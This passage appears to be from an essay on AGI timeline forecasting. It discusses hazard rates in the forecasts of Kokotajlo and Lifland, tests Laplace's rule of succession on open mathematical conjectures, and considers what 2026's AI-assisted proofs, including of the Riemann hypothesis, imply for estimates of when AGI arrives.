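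The most likely single year for AGI in Kokotajlo's forecast is 2028, but the yearly chance, given that AGI hasn't already arrived, keeps rising after that. A later year can have a smaller share of the total probability and still have a higher hazard rate, because the hazard rate is that share divided by the probability that AGI hasn't arrived before that year, which also shrinks over time.

Ord describes the remaining 24% as spread over ever more distant terms, but the figures for the first three terms would be the same if some of it were the chance that AGI never arrives. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is a date after 2050, so the chance that AGI never arrives is at most 10%. More than 10% is also left at the end of 2050, so the yearly chance of AGI between 2037 and 2050 averages at most about 6%. The tail is only rough, however, because Kokotajlo's earlier figure for no AGI by 2050 was 6%.

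Eli Lifland, another forecaster at the project, gave a forecast with a similar pattern for an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in December 2025 were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085. These imply an average yearly chance of about 7% until mid-2027, 11% from then until mid-2032, and 3% from then until 2085. As before, up to 10% of the probability could be that it never happens.

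### Forecasts that moved earlier while AGI failed to arrive

Forecasters can push their dates back for reasons other than another few months passing without AGI. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Most of the shift came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less of it came from new evidence.

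Over the next three months, new evidence moved the dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

The main reason was the growth of METR's time horizon for AI agents. New models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That change was a judgement about what coding requires, so it is weaker evidence than the measured trend. In August the AI Futures Project added forecasts based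 on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, but the dates changed little.

In November, Patel's forecast also moved earlier. In Davidson's central case for yearly trials, by contrast, a full year without AGI in 2026 lowers the yearly chance from 1/369 to 1/370.

Forecasters might all be too optimistic, so it helps to compare their predictions with what happened. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) did this for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated progress, and only slightly.

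Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

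Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that raising a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as raising it from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

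### How much one failure weighs against other evidence

In a model based only on failures, 2026 counts the same as 1974, as one more year without AGI. The FrontierMath score isn't an input. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence, so Todd's results show how much the model omits but don't refute it.

The omission matters because the failures themselves are weak evidence. In Davidson's central case, the chance of AGI within 16 years falls only from 5.1% at the start to 4.2% after 64 failures. Davidson says that, within this framework, a figure below about 5% for 2036 would mainly come from having expected, before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

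For example, suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to AGI being near, with a yearly chance of 10%, and far, with a yearly chance of 0.3%. The overall yearly chance is 5.2%. A year without AGI multiplies the odds of "near" against "far" by 0.9/0.997, or about 0.90. With no other news, the yearly chance falls to 4.9%. But if the year also includes AI progress that was twice as likely under "near" as under "far", the yearly chance rises to 6.5%. Progress only 11% more likely under "near" would cancel out the effect of the failure.

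It is hard to judge how much more likely the progress was if AGI is near. Todd's examples cover only 18 months and largely reflect the same trend, so the missed forecasts aren't independent pieces of evidence. They also concern steps towards AGI rather than AGI itself. If AGI needs several achievements, AI could beat every forecast on mathematics and coding and still fall short of AGI because it lacked one ability, such as learning on the job.

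### Laplace's rule and 206 conjectures

Mathematical conjectures are a better test than AGI of whether counting failures works, because there are hundreds of them and people know roughly when each was posed.

Sempere (2023), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, collected 206 unsolved conjectures and counted each year since a conjecture was posed as one failure. A conjecture posed in 1970 had 52 failures, so the rule gave it a 1/54 chance of being solved in the next year and a 3/56 chance (5.4%) of being solved within three years.

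*Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere, 2022) took its conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022. Sempere left out some, such as those whose Wikipedia entries had too little detail to find a date or a solution. He put the list and the calculated probabilities online within a week, so nobody could choose the conjectures to fit the results.

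AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures found on Wikipedia in 2014, with an update in 2020, and estimated that half of all notable conjectures are solved within about 100 years. The survival curve was close to exponential, so an open conjecture had a roughly constant chance of about 0.7% a year of being solved. Laplace's rule instead gives a conjecture a 1.9% chance a year when it is 50 years old and 0.5% when it is 200.

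The table compares the two for Sempere's 206 conjectures. The averages for Laplace's rule come from the 10,000 simulations in Sempere's code.

| Years from November 2022 | Average solved, Laplace's rule | 90% range | 98% range | Average solved, constant chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 | 13.8 |

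The experiment could therefore help show whether the chance of a solution falls with age. If only seven conjectures had been solved after five years, that would fit the constant chance and lie outside even the 98% range for Laplace's rule. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate. For example, people may forget quickly solved conjectures, which would hide a high early chance and make the curve look more constant than it is.

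Sempere planned to check the results after three, five and ten years. The first check was due in November 2025, but Sempere does not appear to have published a result.

Even with a result, the ranges would be too narrow, because the simulations treat each conjecture as independent. A commenter on *An in-progress experiment* pointed out that solutions are correlated, so the experiment is closer to a single observation than to 206. Sempere agreed but still expected the experiment to be informative.

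AI has made this objection much stronger, because one new system can solve many problems at once. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, according to Todd. The first three years of Sempere's experiment ended before then, but the five-year check in November 2027 will include these solutions. If the count is as expected after three years but far higher than expected after five, the likely reason is a change in the methods used to attempt the problems.

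Sempere suggested that if Laplace's rule failed the first check, one could add imaginary trials, like Davidson's virtual successes, and test the adjusted rule on the later counts. An adjustment based on the years before 2026 would not account for the new AI systems, so it would probably fail too.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. His conjecture remained unproven for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with the AI model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the proof-checking language Lean and its library of mathematics, endorsed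 the proof the next day.

No version of the proof is short enough for a person to read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages. This doesn't matter for a forecast, because the question was whether anyone would prove the hypothesis.

Laplace's rule, applied after 166 yearly failures, gives a 1/168, or 0.6%, chance that someone would prove the conjecture in 2026. The rule also gives a 45% chance that at least one of 100 equally old conjectures is proved in a given year, so a single proof is little evidence against it, even though whichever conjecture was proved would look like a striking exception. Headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) draw attention to the solved problem, while nobody reports that another conjecture has gone one more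 year without a proof.

Adding more successes doesn't remove this bias. *A digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture* (Tao, 2026) discusses another of the year's AI-assisted proofs. The conjecture states that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie within a circle of radius 1, then each zero is at most 1 away from a critical point, where the derivative is zero. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it comes to a forecaster's attention now because it has a proof.

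A list fixed in advance avoids the problem because it also includes the cases in which nothing happened. Gott's tests on plays and world leaders had this strength, and so does Sempere's experiment.

The Millennium Prize problems are another such list, though a short one. The Clay Institute chose seven problems in 2000, and only one, the Poincaré conjecture, was solved in the next quarter of a century (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Jenny Nielsen y la fiebre de los problemas del milenio*, 2026). That is one solution in roughly 150 problem-years, close to the constant rate that AI Impacts found. If this rate had continued, the chance that at least one of the remaining six would be solved in 2026 would have been about 4%, and the chance of two or more well below 1%. But OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six in September, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November.

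This is better evidence that the rate has changed than the Riemann hypothesis on its own, because the Clay Institute fixed the list in advance. The two solutions aren't independent, but their common cause, the new AI systems, is the change in question. This suggests that decades of failure to build AGI with old methods may be weak evidence about the chance of success with new ones. It doesn't show that AGI is near, because computers can check a proof line by line, but many tasks AGI must do have no such test.

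### A chance that rises now can still fall later

The proof of the finite-total test showed that changing the yearly chances for any finite number of years doesn't affect whether their sum is finite. So even if the yearly chance of AGI rises from 2026 to 2033, AGI may still never arrive.

Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, leaves a 24% chance that AGI has not arrived by January 2037. The table shows two ways of continuing the forecast from there. In one, the yearly chance of AGI stays at 3.7% forever. In the other, it starts at 8% and shrinks by 8% of its current value each year, perhaps because growth in compute and research staff has slowed.

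| | Constant 3.7% a year | Starts at 8% and shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrived by the end of 2050 | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Not arrived by the end of 2060 | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| Not arrived by the end of 2100 | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Probability of never | 0 | 8.6% |

Both continuations fit all the published figures. They are identical up to January 2037, and both have a 90th percentile in 2060, consistent with the published "after 2050". Todd's results, METR's time horizons and the year's proofs are all evidence about the period before 2037.

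Evidence about the near term still limits the probability of never, which can't exceed the probability that AI hasn't arrived by 2037. Suppose rapid progress convinced Kokotajlo to halve that probability from 24% to 12% without changing the yearly chances after that. The probability of never in the right-hand column would also halve, to 4.3%. But if AI still hadn't arrived in January 2037, the probability of never would be 36% in either case.
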